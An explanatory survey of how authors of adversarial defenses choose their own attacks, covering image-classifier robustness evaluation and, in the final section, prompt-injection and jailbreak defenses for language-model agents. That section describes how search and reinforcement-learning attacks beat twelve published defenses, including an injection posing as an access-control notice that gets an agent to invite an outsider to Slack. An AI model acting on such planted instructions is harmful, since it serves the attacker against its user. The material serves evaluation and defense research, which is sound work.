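# Researcher degrees of freedom when authors of adversarial defenses choose their own attacks

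## What does a defense paper claim, and how is the claim tested?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that has been deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make the model get it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, trace the idea to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a practical way to compute such inputs for neural networks. A defense is a change to the model, its training or the software around it, intended to stop these inputs from working. When researchers propose a defense, their evidence is usually a test in which they attack their own model and report how often it still gives the right answer.

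In the best-known image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction would raise the model's error. A person sees no change, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They argue that small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the error shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for an image because it has so many inputs.

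With language models, the altered input is text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. One defense, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, and found that the benchmark's fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When they searched for injections that would beat this particular defense, the success rate rose above 95%. One successful injection was written as an access-control notice that required the model to complete a "validation" before going ahead with the user's request. The validation consisted of inviting an outsider to the company's Slack. Repeating the user's request doesn't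 help against an injection that presents the attacker's task as a step towards fulfilling that request.

### The threat model

A robustness figure has no meaning without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

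An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, the makers of a malware detector care about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and much less about the reverse.

A threat model for images usually limits the attacker's changes with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a perturbation size, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, most authors allow an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3. A black pixel may then brighten to 0.3 and a white one darken to 0.7, but people can still read the digit. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial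 Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) illustrates this with a 7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Real attackers need not respect either limit, so withstanding changes within them is far from enough to make a model secure. Carlini and colleagues keep the convention because, they argue, a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

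A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Evaluators usually start from the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Its security should depend only on a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key.

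Language models fit this scheme badly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a norm makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, so turning a cat into a dog is not an attack. A harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always leave the prompt unbounded. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and evaluators commonly have a second language model judge it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals on which an attack works. Researchers defending a language model therefore have more to decide before they can measure anything, and Rando and colleagues judged that even the older, tidier problem was still largely unsolved.

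### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Take $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$, and a distance $D$ given by the chosen norm. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which every allowed perturbation leaves the answer correct:

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x_i,x')\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

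The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as 0, because the allowed changes include making no change.

The difficulty is the word "every". Even a small image has far more allowed variants than anyone could check, so evaluators run an attack $A$, which picks one variant of each input, and report

$$\hat R_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(A(x_i,y_i))=y_i\,\big]$$

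If an input counts towards $R$, the model answers correctly on all its allowed variants, including the one the attack picks, so the input also counts towards $\hat R_A$. Hence $R(f)\le\hat R_A(f)$ for every attack that stays within the limits. (If the defense uses randomness, the same holds for averages over its random draws.) The gap between the two numbers is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example the attack missed, because the model answers correctly on the variant it picked but wrongly on another.

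A weak attack can only make a defense look more robust than it is, and testing on ten times as many images would not reduce that error. Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, can be too high or too low by chance, and the error shrinks as the test set grows. Adding attacks does help if the evaluator scores the worst case per input, counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. If one attack breaks 30 images out of 100 and a second breaks 30 different ones, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, and the two together give 40%.

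An example from Carlini shows how weak an attack can be and still give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Every MNIST image lies within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.5 from a plain grey square. An attack allowed perturbations of that size can therefore return the grey square every time, without looking at the model, and since there are ten digits, no classifier can then score above about 10%. A defense paper accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference, nevertheless reported more than 60% accuracy at this size, because its evaluation used an attack weaker than returning the grey square.

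Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the argument in terms of expected loss and named the gap "obscurity", meaning that a model has many adversarial examples which a given attack fails to find. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels, the original evaluation of PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up each image before classifying it, gave 75% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training, scored 47%. A stronger attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but barely changed that of adversarial training, which reversed the ranking of the two defenses.

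A measured attack success rate, by contrast, is a lower bound. A rate of 0.5% means that attackers can succeed at least that often. Defensive distillation, a training method then regarded as a promising defense, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In an early example of stronger testing, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

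### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for a damaging variant of an image is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD requires a loss function $L$, whose value grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.

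The attacker begins at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image, which helps to avoid places where the gradient happens to be useless. From there the attacker computes the gradient and moves every pixel a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result lies outside the allowed region, a projection, written $\Pi$, returns it to the nearest point inside. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm that only means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and to the range of real pixel values. In symbols, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes,

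$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker repeats the step and the projection a set number of times, then starts again from a new random point and keeps any variant that fools the model. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, with no random start, is the fast gradient sign method, the one behind the panda.

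Testing a defense requires choosing several settings. The threat model specifies the norm and $\epsilon$. The attack's settings are the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss function. The evaluator also chooses the test images. The settings depend on each other. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with $\epsilon=8$. Seven such steps can change a pixel by at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Their hardest test used 20 steps, which lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

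Madry et al. restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that PGD never finds. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it may not apply to a new defense.

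### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense after that defense has been fully specified. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attack inputs, reused unchanged against every defense. Running PGD with its default settings falls between the two, because it computes new inputs for the model being tested, but nobody has considered why this defense might make it fail.

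When PGD fails, it is often because the defense gives it no useful gradient to follow. Suppose the defense passes each image through a cleaning step $g$ before classifying it, and $g$ involves rounding or some other operation with no useful derivative. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can't find them by following the gradient. Evaluators call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a way around it. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, $g(x)\approx x$, the attack runs $g$ as usual when computing the model's answer but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Against a defense that transforms its input at random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Both techniques are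 simple, but a person has to read the defense to see which one applies.

Security researchers judge a defense by the strongest attacker in its threat model because real attackers choose their method after seeing the defense. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its authors have to show that no attack can work. Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, but an adversary will look for that failure. They also see little sense in threat models that allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but forbid 1,000.

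Nasr and colleagues accept computational difficulty as a defense in cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than anyone can muster, but not when a cluster of graphics processors can break the defense in a day. The strongest-attacker rule also requires attackers to keep to the paper's stated threat model. Somebody who fools the model with a larger change, or under a different norm, has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim.

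### Who chooses the attack

In most defense papers, the people who gain from a high robust accuracy also choose the test. Vassilev and colleagues ask whoever proposes a defense to try to break it as well, but they add that this work is hard and slow, which often makes the evaluations less reliable. Carlini and colleagues write that after spending months making a defense work, researchers must try as hard as they can to show that it does not. Few others will do this for them, since Carlini and colleagues estimate that only one paper re-evaluates existing defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

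Two recent papers show how ordinary these decisions are. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but limited computing power meant running it on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and for 40 steps instead of the default 100. The paper discloses both changes and estimates that they raise scores by about half a percentage point relative to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Every model in the comparison was treated alike, so the ranking may well be unaffected. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy kept falling as the number of steps increased, so 76.10% is the value where testing stopped, and the paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. Nothing here suggests bad faith, but in both papers the reported accuracy depends partly on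 the model and partly on what its authors decided to run.

Statisticians and psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in a study that its authors are free to make and that can change the result. In an experiment on people, these include when to stop collecting data and which participants to leave out. In a defense paper, they include the attack, its settings and the test images.

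P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting only those that reach statistical significance, the conventional threshold at which a result counts as unlikely to be due to chance. Each analysis may be defensible on its own, but it is wrong to leave out the ones that missed the threshold.

Forking paths are choices that depend on what the researchers saw along the way, so the result is selected even if they ran only one analysis. For example, an author might run one attack and stop because its success rate looks reasonable, but would have tried a stronger attack if the rate had been too low to be believable. This author has not discarded or hidden any results, but the choice of test still depended on the first result.

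## Which attack settings can an author choose, and how far does each move the result?

Anyone testing an image classifier has to choose the norm, the perturbation size, the test images and the settings of PGD. They also have to choose the attack algorithm, the software that runs it, how to handle any randomness in the defense, and how to combine the results of several attacks. Researchers have measured the effects of these choices, usually one or two at a time and on a handful of models. The effects range from a tenth of a percentage point to more than 60 points, and they depend so heavily on the model that nobody can use them as a standard correction for a paper that made a particular choice.

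### Adversarial logit pairing

In early 2018 adversarial training worked on small images but had done little for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to fix this by adding a term to the training loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The new term penalizes any difference between the logits $z(x)$ for a clean image and the logits $z(\tilde x)$ for its adversarial version. Over a batch of $m$ images, training minimizes

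$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(z(x_i),z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual loss of adversarial training, $d$ measures the difference and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. With pixel changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, they reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack. Their own version of adversarial training scored 3.9%, and the best earlier defense 1.5%.

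Kannan and colleagues ran eight attacks and reported the lowest accuracy that any of them produced, which is more than many papers do. But four of the attacks took only one step, and none took more than 10. All eight were targeted, which makes the attacker's job harder. They chose targeted attacks because ImageNet has many classes that are nearly alike, such as certain dog breeds, and because Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for that dataset.

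Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model that the first group had released. They started with that group's evaluation code and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. Then they wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. Under the same 16-level limit, and still with targeted attacks, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its target label 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. When they plotted the loss around test images, they found that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, so PGD took longer to find an adversarial example but still found one.

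The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models, so the fall cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published numbers came from models they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception-family network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) made the missing comparison in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* by attacking each model with several settings. One of the models was another released logit-pairing model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes at low resolution. They also trained models with two methods from the original paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

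| Model | Default PGD, one run | More and larger steps, one run | The same with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

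On MNIST, the default attack used 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger one used 200 steps of about 0.2. The last column adds 10,000 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues went from 10 steps of 2 brightness levels to 400 steps of 4 levels, and then added 100 restarts. The released logit-pairing model beats adversarial training by 6 points under the default settings but loses by almost 13 under the strongest ones.

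Logit pairing did help in some cases. When Mosbach and colleagues added it to training on half clean and half adversarial images, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST. When all the training images were adversarial, it changed accuracy by 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on MNIST. Each test used 1,000 images, so 0.2 points is two images.

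### Steps, step size and restarts

The effect of adding attack steps can vary widely between models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for a simple classifier to use. It measures the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under PGD with 10 steps and with 200, using five restarts for each of two step sizes in both cases. With 200 steps, the share was at least 20 percentage points lower for 17 of the encoders. It fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16.

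The 10-step scores did not predict which encoders would collapse. The rank correlation between an encoder's 10-step score and its later loss was −0.006. These encoders had no defense, so the study measures how PGD behaves on ordinary networks, not how often defense papers go wrong. The longer attack took 41 GPU-hours and the shorter one about 2, which suggests why authors stop early.

The accuracy of adversarially trained models usually changes much less. In *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a way to reuse adversarial examples during training, raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 200 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.23% to 52.13%. An author who sees so little change may conclude that the attack cannot lower accuracy any further.

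Adding restarts to an attack can lower accuracy even when adding steps barely changes it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports 57.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for a network trained adversarially on small ImageNet images and then trained on CIFAR-10. With 100 steps, accuracy was 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, who had led the work on logit pairing, then attacked the model with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Hendrycks and colleagues published this figure and noted that evaluating with restarts was not yet standard practice. Their model was still 7.1 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training, which nobody had attacked as hard.

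Restarts help when only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one random start succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $r$ independent starts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. For $q=0.001$, a single run will almost always miss the adversarial example, but 1,000 runs will find it 63% of the time. Mądry and colleagues had found no outliers among their restarts, but when Mosbach and colleagues ran 10,000 restarts against a model trained with clean logit pairing, they found images for which PGD succeeded only from a good starting point. The number of restarts needed therefore depends on the defense, and the defense's author doesn't know that number beforehand. Running 100 steps with 1,000 restarts takes 100,000 gradient computations per image, 5,000 times as many as a single run of 20 steps.

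Step size gets less attention than either. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) covers classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data. In an earlier version of the work, PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method, which reviewers found odd because PGD is meant to refine that one-step attack. The researchers then tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10, always with 10 steps, and found that the conventional choice, the largest perturbation size divided by the number of steps, was the weakest of the five. They attribute this to clipping at small perturbation sizes. The measurement doesn't depend on that explanation, which is doubtful because a value clipped at the boundary of the allowed region ends up on the boundary, where a single large step would also have put it.

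### Algorithm, loss and software

A well-known attack can be weak against a particular model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The model's accuracy was between 55.4% and 56.6% under three settings of PGD, but 65.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which came from the paper that had defeated defensive distillation. The paper's own model scored 62.5% under the strongest PGD setting and 64.9% under Carlini–Wagner, so its method improved on TRADES by 7 points under PGD but not under Carlini–Wagner.

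An author who has chosen an attack must still choose an implementation, because several libraries offer their own version. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. It ran each with its default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined.

They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result that all of them achieved together. For each image they noted the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded. This gives a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against perturbation size. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve for attack $a$, and $A_*$ the area under the curve obtained by taking, for every image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found. If $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0$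 the size at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero, the score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_*}$$

Cinà and colleagues score each attack on "optimality", which they average over several models. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0%. Optimality measures the attack and is not a robust accuracy.

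The widest gap they describe is for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For perturbations measured by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in a library called ART. The main difference they found was that ART uses five random starts by default and the original uses one. Because the number of passes was fixed, the extra starts weakened the attack by using up computation it needed to search at smaller perturbation sizes. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which more defense papers use, the gap was smaller, with 97.5% for the original code and 77.5% for ART.

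The loss function may account for another gap. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct class. AdvLib's default loss compares the logit of the correct class with those of other classes. When a model is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can shrink almost to zero, and a loss based on logits avoids this. Cinà and colleagues did not swap the losses to confirm the cause, and the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

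They also found five programming errors, mostly ones that made an attack crash, which an author will notice. They point out that many implementations also return the last image the attack tried instead of the best one, which is harder to notice. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, advises anyone using a ready-made attack to check the code first. An author could in good faith report "APGD with default settings" and have run a much weaker attack than readers would assume.

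### Randomness in the defense

Published estimates of robust accuracy for some defenses differ so much that it is hard to tell what the true value is. DiffPure adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before the image goes to the classifier. Its original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) cites three later estimates by other groups of 46.84%, 45.83% and 16.8%.

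The result depends partly on how the attacker computes the gradient. The diffusion model runs many times for each image, and an exact gradient through all of those runs can take an impractical amount of memory. The DiffPure paper used a method that needs less. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objects that this method is only as good as its numerical solver, and that nobody had properly compared attacks that use the full gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) avoided the memory problem with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It averaged the gradient over 10 random draws and found DiffPure weaker than originally claimed. The 2024 paper also questions whether AutoAttack, the standard package, is reliable in this setting. AutoAttack has a version for randomized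 defenses, but the DiffPure paper had found cases where that version was weaker than the ordinary one.

The lowest estimates also depend on whether the attacker knows the random draw in advance. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, a purifier of this type scored 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged the gradient over many draws. When they fixed the noise so that the attack and the test used the same draw, the score fell to 23.7%. They count only this last figure as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

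That is open to dispute, because a defense in use would draw fresh noise each time. Write $c_\xi(x')=1$ if the defense classifies the altered image $x'$ correctly under the random draw $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_{x'} c_\xi(x')\Big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[c_\xi(x')\big]$$

Fixing a randomized defense's noise lets the attacker choose the image after seeing the noise rather than before. Even with perfect attacks, this would give a lower accuracy for most randomized defenses. The 23.7% accuracy is against a stronger attacker than the 59.3%, so it belongs to a different threat model.

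An attacker who can't predict the noise may still be able to submit the same image repeatedly, so *DiffBreak* criticizes evaluations that run only one random purification per image. If a defense classifies an image correctly in 70% of random draws, it will classify all ten of ten independent submissions correctly only about 3% of the time. An author who tests each image once in effect assumes that the attacker gets one attempt, and should state this in the threat model.

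For defenses with only a little randomness, averaging gradients matters less than ordinary settings such as the number of steps and the step size. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five randomized defenses that others had broken by averaging gradients. They turned the averaging off and changed only the ordinary settings, and the attacks still succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Against one of the defenses, the attack succeeded with 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

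### Norm and perturbation size

The choice of norm decides which failures an evaluation can reveal. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another diffusion-based purifier, includes a test with an attack from DiffBreak that does not limit the change to each pixel. The attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep the image looking much the same. Two standard purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and TARO's own purifier scored 90.1%. The zeros don't refute a claim about the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but a reader who sees only $\ell_\infty$ results would not know that these two purifiers fail completely against a different kind of small change. TARO's 90.1% is an upper bound, obtained with an attack that is older than the defense.

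Perturbation size affects the result because a larger limit gives the attacker more room. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for adversarial training with a limit of 8 brightness levels. Mosbach and colleagues allowed 16 levels and measured 16.0% with only 10 steps of PGD, though their smaller network explains part of the gap. Authors may also set the limit to suit the comparison they want to make. Huang and colleagues chose an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.375 of one brightness level, about a twentieth of the usual 8, so that all their undefended encoders would keep some accuracy under the short attack. This choice suited their purpose, and they reported it. But a result like "60% under PGD" means little without the perturbation size, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, found that even the ranking of two attacks can depend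 on it.

### Test images

Strong attacks are slow, so authors often run them on a sample of the test set. If the sample is random, the error is easy to estimate. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for 100 images, 3 points for 1,000, and 1 point for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. If two groups test two defenses on separate samples of 100 images, the margin on the difference in accuracy is about 14 points, which is larger than the improvement many papers claim. The margin is smaller if the groups use the same images.

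The 52.9% accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues report from 1,000 images therefore has a range of roughly 50% to 56%. The 57.2% accuracy without restarts is outside that range, so the restarts very probably lowered the accuracy, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Running the attack with and without restarts on the same 1,000 images would have shown the exact effect on those images.

Sampling error favors the defense only if the author chooses among samples. If a model's robust accuracy is 50% and its author reports the best result from ten separate samples of 100 images, the expected result is nearly 58%. With samples of 1,000 images, it is a little over 52%.

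Authors also choose which images to count when they calculate accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both leave out images that the model gets wrong before any attack. This is a reasonable way to isolate the attack's effect, but it gives higher numbers than the usual definition, which counts all images. The model of Hendrycks and colleagues had 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 57.4% under attack. Dividing the second figure by the first would raise the reported result to 65.9%, without any change to the model or the attack.

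### Combining several attacks

An author who runs more than one attack has to combine the results into a single figure. If a model classifies ten images correctly and attack A breaks images 1 to 4, accuracy under that attack is 60%. If attack B breaks images 3 to 7, accuracy under that attack is 50%. The author could report the average, 55%, or the result of the stronger attack, 50%. The author could also report the worst case per input, which counts an image as broken if either attack breaks it. Together the attacks break images 1 to 7, so this method gives 30%, and it is the only one of the three that fits the definition of robust accuracy.

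Averaging is particularly bad because an author can raise the result by adding useless attacks. If a third attack breaks none of the ten images, the average rises from 55% to 70%. Under the worst-case rule, an additional attack can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

Careful papers often report the strongest attack, which is much better than averaging across attacks. Kannan and colleagues did this for logit pairing, and the "best attack" column in Carmon and colleagues' results matches the lowest score from any single attack on each model. But this method still counts an image as robust if only a weaker attack breaks it. Cinà and colleagues built their reference curve from the best attack on each image, and none of the 102 implementations matched that curve on its own, although a few came very close.

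The same choice arises when an author runs one attack repeatedly. Averaging over ten runs of PGD makes the figure more precise but doesn't make the attack any stronger. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two versions of attention, a mechanism for weighting parts of the input. Its first evaluation averaged attack success over several runs. A later one gave PGD three random starts for each input, and success rates rose on all the datasets. The models with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the others, so the paper's conclusion still held.

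A reader usually can't convert one kind of figure into another. If two attacks leave accuracies of $a$ and $b$, the worst-case accuracy per input can lie anywhere from $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ to $\min(a,b)$. For the attacks on the ten images, the range is 10% to 50%, and a reader would need a list of which images each attack broke to find that the answer is 30%.

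## What can the author of a language-model defense choose?

An author testing an image classifier can start from PGD, a customary perturbation size and a test set with known labels. Researchers who defend a language model have no such defaults. They choose which model to protect, which harmful goals to test, whether to replay old attacks or run a live attacker against the defense, whether to use human attackers as well as programs, how many attempts and conversation turns to allow, and who judges the replies. Most of this work concerns prompt injections or jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse.

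### Twelve defenses, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who broke Prompt Sandwiching, tested 12 defenses in all. They released the study in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They picked defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Three change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four filter out suspicious text, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. They left out defenses in which the model fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks, but because the study excluded them, its 12 failures out of 12 are not a failure rate for the whole field.

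They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense. They used reinforcement learning against four of them. They gave a language model the method section of the defense's paper, let it make five attempts per session with feedback after each, and updated its weights over 32 sessions per test case. Against the other eight, they held a contest for human attackers and ran a search in which a language model rewrote its most promising earlier attempts for up to 800 queries. They had as much freedom as any defense author, but they needed only one attack that worked. A scoring error could still have produced a false success, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

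Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, and against StruQ, which trains it to ignore instructions inside data. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt optimized against known attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspect text, and the Data Sentinel paper reported that it missed almost no injections. The new attack evaded this check and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

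MELON is the clearest example of how much knowledge of a defense helps an attack. It runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a different one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full details of it.

Seven of the defenses are add-ons that Nasr and colleagues tested on the same base models, using 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack here is a single template that comes with the benchmark.

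| Defense | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
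| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard, a classifier that flags likely injections, did somewhat better than the rest. Across four base models, the search beat it between 49% and 71% of the time. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so anyone who tested with that model and attack could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters, let through 28% of the fixed attacks on Gemini and none on GPT-5 Mini. The choice of base model alone could have made it look useless or flawless.

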